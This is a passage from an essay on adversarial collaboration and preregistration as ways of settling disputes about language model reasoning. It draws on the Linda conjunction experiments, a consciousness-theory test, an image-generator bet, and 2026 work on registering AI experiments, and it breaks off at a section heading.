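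The best-known rules for agreeing on a test come from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Their dispute concerned Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is bright and cares about discrimination. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

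The mistake also appeared when researchers asked one group of people how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and another group how many are "bank tellers and feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was the cause. It can include people who are only one or the other, as in an invitation to "friends and colleagues", so some readers might have counted all the feminists too. He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read that way, and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the mistake would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

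| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra category | Experiment 3: five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, each person also estimated the number of high school teachers, and Kahneman's prediction held. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig dropped the extra category, and the mistake vanished with his phrase. Kahneman used five extra categories and asked people to rank them all first, and the mistake came back. Nobody had expected the extra categories to matter. If the three had stopped after one experiment, the winner would have depended on which one they ran.

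Kahneman admitted that the second experiment surprised him completely, and Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, but they still disagreed about the explanation. Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. It reports that participants made the mistake about Linda but not about a second character, James, and that the results did not support Hertwig's explanation.

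Mellers and colleagues drew up eight suggestions from the experience. If the disagreement is deep, the parties should appoint an arbiter they both trust. They should look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and say beforehand how they would interpret results that went against them, with the arbiter recording the answers. If they dispute unpublished data, the first study should include a replication. They should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another. They should also agree to write one article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. The arbiter should control the data and be able to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. The parties should keep to deadlines and give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

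Mellers and colleagues first presented the method as new, but they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

The rule about recording interpretations addresses a problem Kahneman described in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he expected, she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view within minutes, which he called the "15 IQ point benefit". He did the same when she designed a test of his theory.

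Kahneman's explanation is that people reason forward from a theory to its consequences, and they struggle to think of the extra assumption that would save the theory from a result that has not happened. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption much more easily. He therefore expected people to go back on their commitments in good faith. Written predictions can't prevent this, but they let readers see which explanations were added after the result.

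### The case for joint design and its record

Preregistration alone can't keep a skeptic from choosing a careless prompt. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Keep your enemies close* that open-science rules impose some discipline but can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their preferred theories. An opponent who helps design the study can object to a definition before it affects the result.

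In Times Higher Education's *'Adversarial collaboration' makes feuding scholars work together*, the psychologist Cory Clark described a conservative researcher who joined more liberal colleagues to study whether conservatives are more closed-minded. The team concluded that the usual questionnaires had been designed to make conservatives look authoritarian. They examined 50 tests and discarded all but one.

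There is less evidence on whether the method changes minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 of the 87 people contacted, representing 13 of 18 projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No one said the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

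Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also rated the result as better than their other research. All but two of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only under the right conditions. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. They also rely on participants' judgments of their own work. The survey is better evidence that such projects can be finished without much conflict than that they settle disputes.

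### A test of two theories of consciousness

The largest recent example shows that two sides can agree on a lot beforehand and still disagree afterwards. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents expect that network to be mainly toward the back of the cortex.

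Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to register the design, the predictions and what would count as passing or failing. The neutral teams then collected and analyzed the data without the supporters. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, magnetic sensors, or electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients. For the fMRI and magnetic data, they refined the analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest, much as a tester might tune prompts on development problems.

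| Question | Integrated information theory: prediction and result | Global neuronal workspace theory: prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mostly at the back, with the front adding nothing. The data agreed, but the parties had not treated this prediction as critical. | Also in the prefrontal cortex. The image's category was there, but its orientation was mostly absent. |
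| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back continues. It did, though information about orientation did not last. | Bursts occur in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears. The second burst was generally missing. |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. The synchrony was only brief. | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialized for the image's category, briefly. The registered measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. |

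Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged central claims of both theories, and left readers to judge which theory fared better. They had agreed on criteria for individual predictions but had no formal way to combine results across predictions and recording methods.

Each side stressed the results that suited it. In their part of the published discussion, proponents of integrated information theory said their first two predictions had succeeded. They suggested that the third may have failed because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the researchers had selected electrodes by a looser rule than the registered one. Ferrante and colleagues reported that a stricter selection gave similar results, but it could not make up for the shortage of electrodes in the early visual areas.

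*GNW theoretical framework* argues that the study confirmed several important predictions of the workspace theory, including a burst of activity after an image appears, even when the image is irrelevant to the person's task. It adds that the theory's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which the study could not test because it used only clearly visible images. That may be correct, but the choice of images was part of a design that the theory's supporters had helped develop, and such an objection would have been more useful before the experiment.

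People outside the collaboration had not agreed to the test. Zimmer (2025), reporting for the New York Times, describes an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, one of the letter's organizers, said the results seemed to have had no effect on the theories. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, replied that the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. A follow-up in monkeys and mice is under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan, and its authors include supporters of both theories.

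A claim about reasoning is easier to test than one about consciousness in one respect, because the parties can let a single score on one family of problems decide the result. But the consciousness study took seven years from first plans to publication, and a company might retire a language model long before a study that slow was finished. The parties would therefore need to finish within weeks.

### Dividing the work in a test of reasoning

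The sequence below adapts the method to a reasoning claim. It is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried the whole of it.

1. The parties agree on the bounded claim, the budgets, the verdict rule and a judge. Each gives the judge written predictions.
2. The claimant develops prompts and a harness (the code that runs the model) on development problems, within the search budget.
3. The claimant gives the judge the frozen setup, and the skeptic gives the judge a pool of new problems. Neither side sees the other's material until both have delivered.
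4. Each side can veto unfair items, and the judge settles contested vetoes.
5. The judge or an outside body draws the test problems at random, runs the model and applies the verdict rule.

The claimant controls elicitation because they want the model to succeed and can't easily blame a prompt they chose. However, the claimant could abuse this control by putting the solution in the setup. For the if-then problems described earlier, a short program that keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows can answer every question, so a claimant who supplied it would be testing the program instead of the model. The parties should list the permitted tools, and the skeptic should be able to read every prompt and the harness code. A claimant who loses may also say that the budget was too small, so the plan should record the claimant's agreement that it was enough.

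The skeptic supplies the problems so that nobody can tune a prompt on them and the skeptic can't later call them too easy. But a skeptic could secretly test the model on many problems and submit the ones it fails. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, and it always gets the same result on the same problem. Out of 120 problems, it will fail about 24. If the skeptic submits those 24 along with 36 that the model solved, the model will score 36 out of 60, or 60%, and the skeptic will win under the three-outcome rule. Marcus and Davis openly did something similar when they screened their GPT-3 examples.

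A ban on testing the problems on the model beforehand is hard to enforce when the model is public. If a program can generate the problems, a better safeguard is to have the skeptic propose the program's settings and the judge run it with a random seed that neither side chose. If the problems are handwritten, the judge can ask the skeptic for every draft and check that competent people can solve a sample of them.

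The parties may also disagree about which part of the problem family matters. In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues propose that rival teams identify where in a range of possible experiments each has the better explanation. The claimant might choose problems with four to eight rules, and the skeptic problems with 32 or more. The judge can draw from both ranges and report separate scores, so neither side wins by choosing the difficulty.

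Each side can veto problems that are ambiguous, have wrong answer keys or contain hints in their prompts, before anyone knows how the vetoes will affect the score. Unlimited vetoes would let a party choose the result. For example, a model with 60% accuracy would usually solve about 36 of 60 problems and lose. Given 72 problems, it would solve about 43, and a claimant who knew which ones it failed could veto 12 of them and win with 43 out of 60. To guard against this, the parties can accept only certain grounds for a veto, limit the number of vetoes, and replace vetoed problems with random draws from a reserve. They should also run the vetoed problems after the verdict and publish those results separately, so readers can see whether one side vetoed mostly problems that would have hurt it.

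The claimant should deliver the prompts at the same time as the skeptic delivers the problems. Otherwise, whoever sees the other's material first can take advantage of it: the claimant can add a hint that fits the problems, or the skeptic can write problems that exploit the prompts' wording.

Each party should predict a score and write down what it would conclude from a win, a loss and an undecided result. A skeptic might write, "If the model gets 42 or more right, I will accept that it can do this kind of deduction, but not that it can do mathematics." Without such a statement, the winner can exaggerate the result and the loser can dismiss it. The judge should reject predictions without numbers, because a vague prediction can fit any score, and either party can refuse to go ahead if the other's promised concession is too small to matter.

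Mellers and colleagues' advice to treat the first study as inconclusive needs some adjustment, because a losing side that can always demand another experiment never has to accept a verdict. The first result should settle the bounded claim, and each side can then propose one follow-up to investigate why that result occurred.

The judge should apply the agreed terms without having to decide what reasoning is. A judge may favor one side, lack the necessary expertise or become unavailable, so the parties should name a replacement and limit the judge's powers in writing. If people grade the answers, they should not know which model or prompt produced them. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues hid the experimental conditions from herself before analyzing the data. The judge should hold the raw answers and be free to publish them if the losing side withdraws.

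### A bet on image composition

No published adversarial collaboration on language model reasoning seems to exist as of December 2026. Psychologists have used language models only to help design a joint study of how people perceive faces in a crowd. The closest precedent for the protocol is a public bet that tested image generators.

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects named in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for instance by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of the fox the astronaut was holding. Scott Alexander predicted that somewhat better models would fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from a lack of real understanding, and that truly solving the problem might require human-level AI.

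Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
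- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer because he thought the substitution had made the prompt harder. Readers objected, and the data-labeling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to grade the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The graders split evenly on whether an object near the llama's tail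 was a bell, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

| Date | Image generator | Who graded | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten graders | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI, five graders | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
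| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

In the second outside grading, Surge AI passed nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures, two of its ten farmer pictures, and none of its pictures for the other three prompts. Another generator, Midjourney, failed on all 50 images. Users of a prediction market had put the chance of a win that year at 62%, and some reacted angrily. In December 2024, Alexander gave a reader's Imagen 3 pictures three out of five. He could not reach Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, for an outside opinion, so he let the bet run.

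On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o produced a correct image for each of the five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, though he said he was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That call could not have changed the result, since Alexander needed only three of the five prompts.

The bet's strengths were that both sides fixed the prompts, the number of images, the date and the pass mark in advance, and named a judge. Its weakest point was the grading, because "correct in every particular" left room for a bettor to pass three prompts where outside graders passed one. The cat prompt was also ambiguous, because the man could be the one wearing the hat. A veto period might have caught this. A short checklist for each picture, with items such as "the bell is attached to the tail", would have reduced the arguments.

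Alexander also got extra chances by trying several generators before the deadline. The original terms called for one model on one day, but in September 2022 he tested four. Google's Parti fell one prompt short, succeeding on a third prompt only with the eleventh image.

Allowing ten images per prompt also meant that the bet did not require reliability. If a generator gets each image right with probability *q*, independently, its chance of passing a prompt is

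*r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^10,

and its chance of winning the bet is

10*r*³(1 − *r*)² + 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*) + *r*⁵.

With *q* = 10%, *r* is 65% and the chance of winning is 77%, so a generator that was wrong nine times out of ten would probably have won. ChatGPT 4o did much better than the terms required, but a narrower win would have been weak evidence of anything more than occasional success.

### Marcus's objection and the terms that would have met it

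Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered image composition. He made two main objections in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. The first was that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar images made for the purpose. The second was that success on a handful of prompts does not establish a general ability. He asked the same model to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He said he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

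Marcus showed that the bet could not rule out training on these prompts, though he offered no evidence that anyone had done it. One of his own examples counts somewhat against memorization. The model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a new scene much like the farmer in the cathedral. When Alexander retested Marcus's old text prompts on a newer GPT-3 in 2022, he also tried similar examples to make sure that OpenAI had not added the originals by hand, as he explained in *My Bet*. He reported no such check when he declared victory in 2025.

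The second objection is stronger. Alexander wrote the five prompts himself, so they were not a random sample from a larger family of prompts. Even if they had been, passing all five would show with 95% confidence only that the generator could pass at least 55% of that family, because 0.55^5 is about 5%. Passing exactly three, enough to win, would put the lower bound at about 19%.

Marcus chose his examples while looking for failures, so they refute the claim that the model can draw any scene but can't be used to estimate how often it fails. Four failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 53% per image, and the bet allowed ten tries. His stage scene was also more complicated than any of the original five. Alexander found a similar limit when the model failed to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key.

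Different terms could have answered most of both objections. Alexander and Vitor could have agreed on a family of scenes, such as those with two to five characters, each with one unusual feature and one specified position. Alexander would choose the generator and fix any extra instructions. Vitor would then write a pool of new scenes, and the judge would draw 60 at random, spread evenly over the number of characters. The generator would get one try at each scene, and graders who did not know its name would score the images with a checklist. Training on the five public prompts would help very little. A company could still train on the whole family, but a generator that then drew unseen scenes correctly would have the ability in question, at least within that family.

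The two men should also have written down what a win would mean. Alexander described the bet as one that AI would "master image compositionality", and Vitor had talked about truly solving the problem, but the terms required success on only 3 of 5 prompts. The terms called for a payment and a public announcement, but didn't require anyone to change his mind. If Vitor had written in advance that three successes would not change his, Alexander could have proposed a harder test in 2022 instead of arguing about what the result meant in 2025.

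Marcus ended by offering Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This bet also needs a definition of "easy." The terms could give Marcus one hour and 30 prompts, restrict him to scenes that a competent illustrator can draw from the description alone, and count a scene as a failure only if the generator gets it wrong in most of ten tries. They would also have to specify how many failures he needs to find.

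## Registering the plan and recording departures from it

A claimant and a skeptic who have agreed on a test need to record it in enough detail that neither can change it unnoticed. Specifying the claim, the prompts and the budgets still leaves many small choices open, such as which exact release of the model to use and what to do when it refuses to answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, illustrated how much such choices can matter by simulating anchoring, the human tendency to shift a numerical estimate toward a number mentioned beforehand.

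Vaccaro ran nine models from three families with three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

specifications, each of which a researcher could defend. On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring. The same researcher could even pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check. Each index comes from one model and one question, so the extremes partly reflect real differences between models and questions. Vaccaro offers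 the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

### What the registration has to contain

The table fills in the remaining fields for the 60-problem test. Most of the fields come from Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents, but the entries are a proposal.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full dated identifier, the company hosting the model and the dates of access; for a downloadable model, the exact file and any compression |
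| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, a listed random seed for each problem if the host accepts seeds |
| Retries | Up to three after a connection error, none after a completed answer |
| Answer extraction | The script itself, which reads the last line beginning "Answer:" |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Counted as wrong |
| Exclusions | Only problems in which the judge finds an error before seeing the model's answers; each gets a random replacement from the reserve |
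| Pilot log | Every model, prompt, setting and problem family tried so far, with dates and scores |
| Later stages | The token limit rises from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 32,000 if more than 5% of answers are unfinished |
| Timestamp | An outside registry receives all the files before the judge draws the problems |

Vaccaro asks for the access date as well as the identifier because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) studied whether models repeat an edit that the prompt lists as tried and rejected. They used OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several hosts. In one condition, Mistral Small 3.2 repeated a rejected edit in 26 of 33 valid answers from one host (79%) and in 47 of 85 from another (55%). The hosts may have received different prompts,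 which could explain part of the gap, but naming one host in the plan removes the problem.

Retrying after a dropped connection is harmless, but a retry after an answer that looks odd or incomplete is an extra attempt and should count toward the attempt budget.

Errors in answer extraction can produce a false result. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared three models' scores with and without written reasoning. An early draft reported that reasoning lowered the models' scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks. But the scoring program took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer, and a model that discusses the options in order mentions A first. When Kurtulush instead scored the letter after the last "Answer", reasoning raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points.

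A second bug affected a programming benchmark. The program left end-of-turn markers in the models' code, so correct code crashed. Fixing this raised one model's score from 15.9% to 62.2% when it was run without reasoning. Kurtulush had preregistered the study before releasing the draft, but this did not prevent either error. Checking about 50 pilot answers by hand against the program's output probably would have. The parties should do this before they freeze the script.

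### Two templates and the place of the pilot

Vaccaro's template is a form for a single study. Researchers enter the exact prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. If a language model grades the answers, they also enter its version and instructions. They mark each analysis as either exploratory or confirmatory, meaning it tests a hypothesis stated in advance. If they plan to check several models or prompts, they list them all and commit to reporting every result. Finally, they attest that data collection has not begun.

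In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe a process for running a whole evaluation project on any kind of AI system. They intend it particularly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. Its six phases are goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The process starts with the purpose of the evaluation because a team choosing a product needs different tests from a team looking for dangerous failures. The evaluators register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase and explain any deviations from it in a final report at the end of the sixth.

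Vaccaro and PREP-Eval differ most on pilot runs. Vaccaro expects researchers to run pilots before registering and to disclose them in the registration, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. In PREP-Eval, pilots come after registration, as part of data collection, and evaluators document any changes that follow.

Vaccaro's order, with the pilot before registration, suits a dispute about reasoning better, because the claimant has to develop prompts before anyone can freeze them. A pilot after registration would give the claimant a reason to revise a prompt that was doing badly. But a plan written before any pilot, as in PREP-Eval, can limit the search for prompts. The parties could get both advantages by registering twice, first the claim, the search budget and the verdict rule, and then the pilot log and the frozen prompts.

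Carro and colleagues illustrate PREP-Eval with six cases. Five are existing evaluations that they rewrote in the format afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical, so these cases provide no evidence on whether the process changes what evaluators do.

Plans can also have stages that depend on earlier results, as long as the rule for choosing them is set before those results are seen. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether automated prompt search really improves small models, and decided in advance that a benchmark needed at least 1,000 test questions to qualify. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, had 977, so they ran it as an exploratory test with no verdict.

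### Proving when the plan was written

A date typed into a document or recorded by the author's own computer proves very little about when a plan was written. Chen and colleagues saved their plans in files with local timestamps and did not deposit them with an outside registry. They wrote one file 14 seconds before the first paid call to a model. The short gap may be innocent, since a researcher who has finished a plan may well start the program at once. They also released a log of every call so readers can check the order of events, but a skeptic would still have to trust the researchers, because both the log and the timestamps come from them.

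An outside timestamp is an easy way to show that the plan existed before the test. The author computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A timestamping service then signs the hash together with the current time. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash again and check that it matches the signed one. The service never needs to see the plan, so the author can keep it private until the test is over.

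Panossian (2026) used this method in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* to study whether two models write more similar programs when they are given a theory as labeled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with a signed timestamp and three commitments through OpenTimestamps, a public timestamping system.

A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. Panossian addressed this by making part of the design depend on a future event. The US standards institute NIST regularly publishes random numbers through its Randomness Beacon. The study took 16 random bits from a broadcast that had not yet happened when the plan was sealed, and used them to determine which half of each of 16 pairs got which format. Nobody could have known the assignment in advance.

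The same method would suit the 60-problem test. The plan could name a future broadcast whose number would seed the program that generates the problems, so not even the judge could choose the seed. The method would help less with handwritten problems, because even if the draw is random, the skeptic has seen the whole pool.

Someone could register several plans in secret and publish only the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point to safeguards at two registries. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes every registration public after a delay. In a dispute between two parties, registering extra plans would not help, because the opponent and the judge already have the only plan that will be used.

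### Cheap experiments and late registrations

Vaccaro discusses an objection by Horton and colleagues (2023), economists who used language models in place of people in experiments. They argued that preregistration works for ordinary experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

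Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and readers can't tell from the paper how many there were. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, which combines the results of published studies. Reanalyzing published results costs almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses in advance. The comparison is only moderately persuasive, since endorsement isn't evidence that registration works.

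Horton and colleagues' objection has some force, because a test that is easy to run is also easy for a critic to repeat. But repeating the published setup will usually give the published result, even if the researcher selected that setup from hundreds. If the critic changes the prompt and gets a different result, there is no way to decide which result counts. The GPT-3 exchange of 2020 stalled at this point, even though each test was easy to run.

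Another objection is that a researcher can explore first, find a setup that works and register only that. Vaccaro answers this with the pilot log and published raw outputs. A dishonest researcher can still leave runs out of the log, but would be making a false statement in a dated document, which is riskier than staying silent.

In a reasoning test, the judge has a better defense against undisclosed prompt trials than trusting the claimant's honesty. Reasoning problems have right answers, so the judge can score the prompt on new ones, which removes the luck from its earlier score no matter how many prompts the claimant tried. Experiments like the one on anchoring often have no right answers, and Vaccaro notes that they have no separate test set to hold back.

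However, testing on new problems doesn't prevent someone from choosing a claim selectively. Suppose a skeptic secretly tests a model on 20 families of logic puzzles and registers a prediction only about the family where the model did worst. The prediction will probably come true on new problems, but readers may take it as typical of the model's reasoning. The pilot log should therefore list the problem families each party tried, as well as the prompts.

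### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard, in which the researcher develops the whole procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available when the procedure is registered, nobody outside the company that builds it can tune the prompts to it.

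Their main concern is p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, a model classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. They assumed that people had written all of them, since public language models were not yet widely available. In the second, a model was given food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories in each pair. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

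Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations each. Some configurations encouraged the false conclusion, such as by describing polished writing as a sign of AI. Others changed the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. They counted a result as manipulated if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the food diaries. They then checked whether the same configuration also met the threshold on the next model released.

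| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 197 | 184 |
| Manipulated results | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Manipulated again on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Did not carry over | 73.9% | 72.7% |

For food diaries, configurations that had produced a false result on the old model did so on the new one 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all configurations. Searching for a good configuration on the old model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the new one, which is what the safeguard should achieve. For peer reviews, some of the advantage remained. Four of the six repeated false results came from prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once.

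The remaining false results are mostly due to a low pass mark of 53 wins in 100 comparisons. If the later day is equally likely to win or lose each comparison, it will reach that mark about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would require 59 wins. Only two of the 184 food results reached 59%, and the higher of them, 62.9%, matches 39 out of 62 usable answers. The researchers had apparently excluded the other 38 answers as unreadable. If they had counted those answers as failures to pick the later day, the figure would have been 39%. A plan registered for the next model therefore still needs a sensible pass mark and a strict rule for exclusions.

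Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Of the seven configurations that had produced manipulated results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed to do so on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 42% to almost 100% even if the cases were independent, and they all depend on the same pair of models.

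In other checks, at least 60% of manipulated results failed to carry over when the researcher deliberately chose the most promising configuration, and at least 50% failed when all the models came from one company. Real effects carried over more often. To test these, Thomas and colleagues selected food diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. An effect that appeared on one model appeared on the next about as often as it did when they retested the same model on a new sample. The median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

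Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not have ruled out manipulation. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a manipulated result under at least one of the 11 configurations, which a researcher who was free to search again could have found.

This safeguard suits a claim about language models in general, such as "language models can't track 32 if-then rules," which should hold for a model that neither side has seen. It doesn't suit a claim about one release, because a result on the next model can't show what the earlier one could do. A claimant could also reasonably object if a prompt tuned to one model had to work unchanged on another. The finding that manipulated setups rarely transfer suggests that honest, carefully tuned ones may not transfer well either.

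A manipulated result may also disappear on a newer model because the model has improved, even if the configuration would have transferred to a model as able as the original. In the peer review task, none of the five models released after Grok 4.20 reached the 3% line under any configuration. These models may be better at the task, or less willing to call a review AI-written.

Replacing the current model with a newer one favors the claimant. Suppose the current model solves 55% of the problems and the next one solves 85%. The claimant passes the registered test with the newer model, but the skeptic may have been right about every model available when they made the bet. The parties can test the claim for each model by running the frozen plan on both with the same new problems. They could also give the claimant a small registered search budget to adapt the prompt to the new model on development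 problems.

The rule needs an exception for companies that build models. A company may use its next model internally for months before releasing it, so it could tune a prompt to a "future" model. If the claimant works for such a company, the plan should require a model from a different company.

### Whether registration restrains researchers

Vaccaro cites a 2015 project to show how often findings in psychology failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with only 36% of the repetitions. The effects in the repetitions were about half as large.

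These figures show that there was a problem, but the evidence for registration as a remedy is weaker. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and Carro and colleagues say that registration tends to reduce false positives. Part of the difference may be due to registration, which can stop researchers from trying different analyses until one is significant and make it harder to leave a null result unreported. But careful researchers may also be more likely to register, and they might have reported more null results anyway. Comparing researchers who chose to register with those who didn't can't easily separate these explanations.

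Medicine enforces registration more strictly than psychology does. Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and to get a regulator's approval, before the trial starts. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, holds more than half a million entries. In psychology, registration depends more on journals and funders, which encourage and sometimes require it.

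Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Readers can find an undisclosed change only by comparing the registration with the paper line by line, which busy reviewers may not do. Vaccaro writes that researchers who study people face growing pressure to disclose deviations, while the norms for AI experiments remain underdeveloped. In a dispute between two parties, someone is more likely to check the paper against the plan, because the loser has a strong reason to do so.

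Some supporters of preregistration warn against expecting too much of it. In the title of a 2021 article that Thomas and colleagues cite, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn call it a "game changer" but "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science." Vaccaro answers several other criticisms, including that registration discourages unexpected discoveries. A registered study can still include exploratory work if it is labeled as such, so this concern is mainly about how reviewers treat work with that label.

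A more serious criticism is that any one registered setup is arbitrary. A plan that fixes one of the 2,430 specifications in the anchoring simulation would produce a trustworthy result for that specification but very little information about the others. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. The 60-problem test does this on a small scale with its list of twelve prompts.

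### Departures from the plan in 2026 studies

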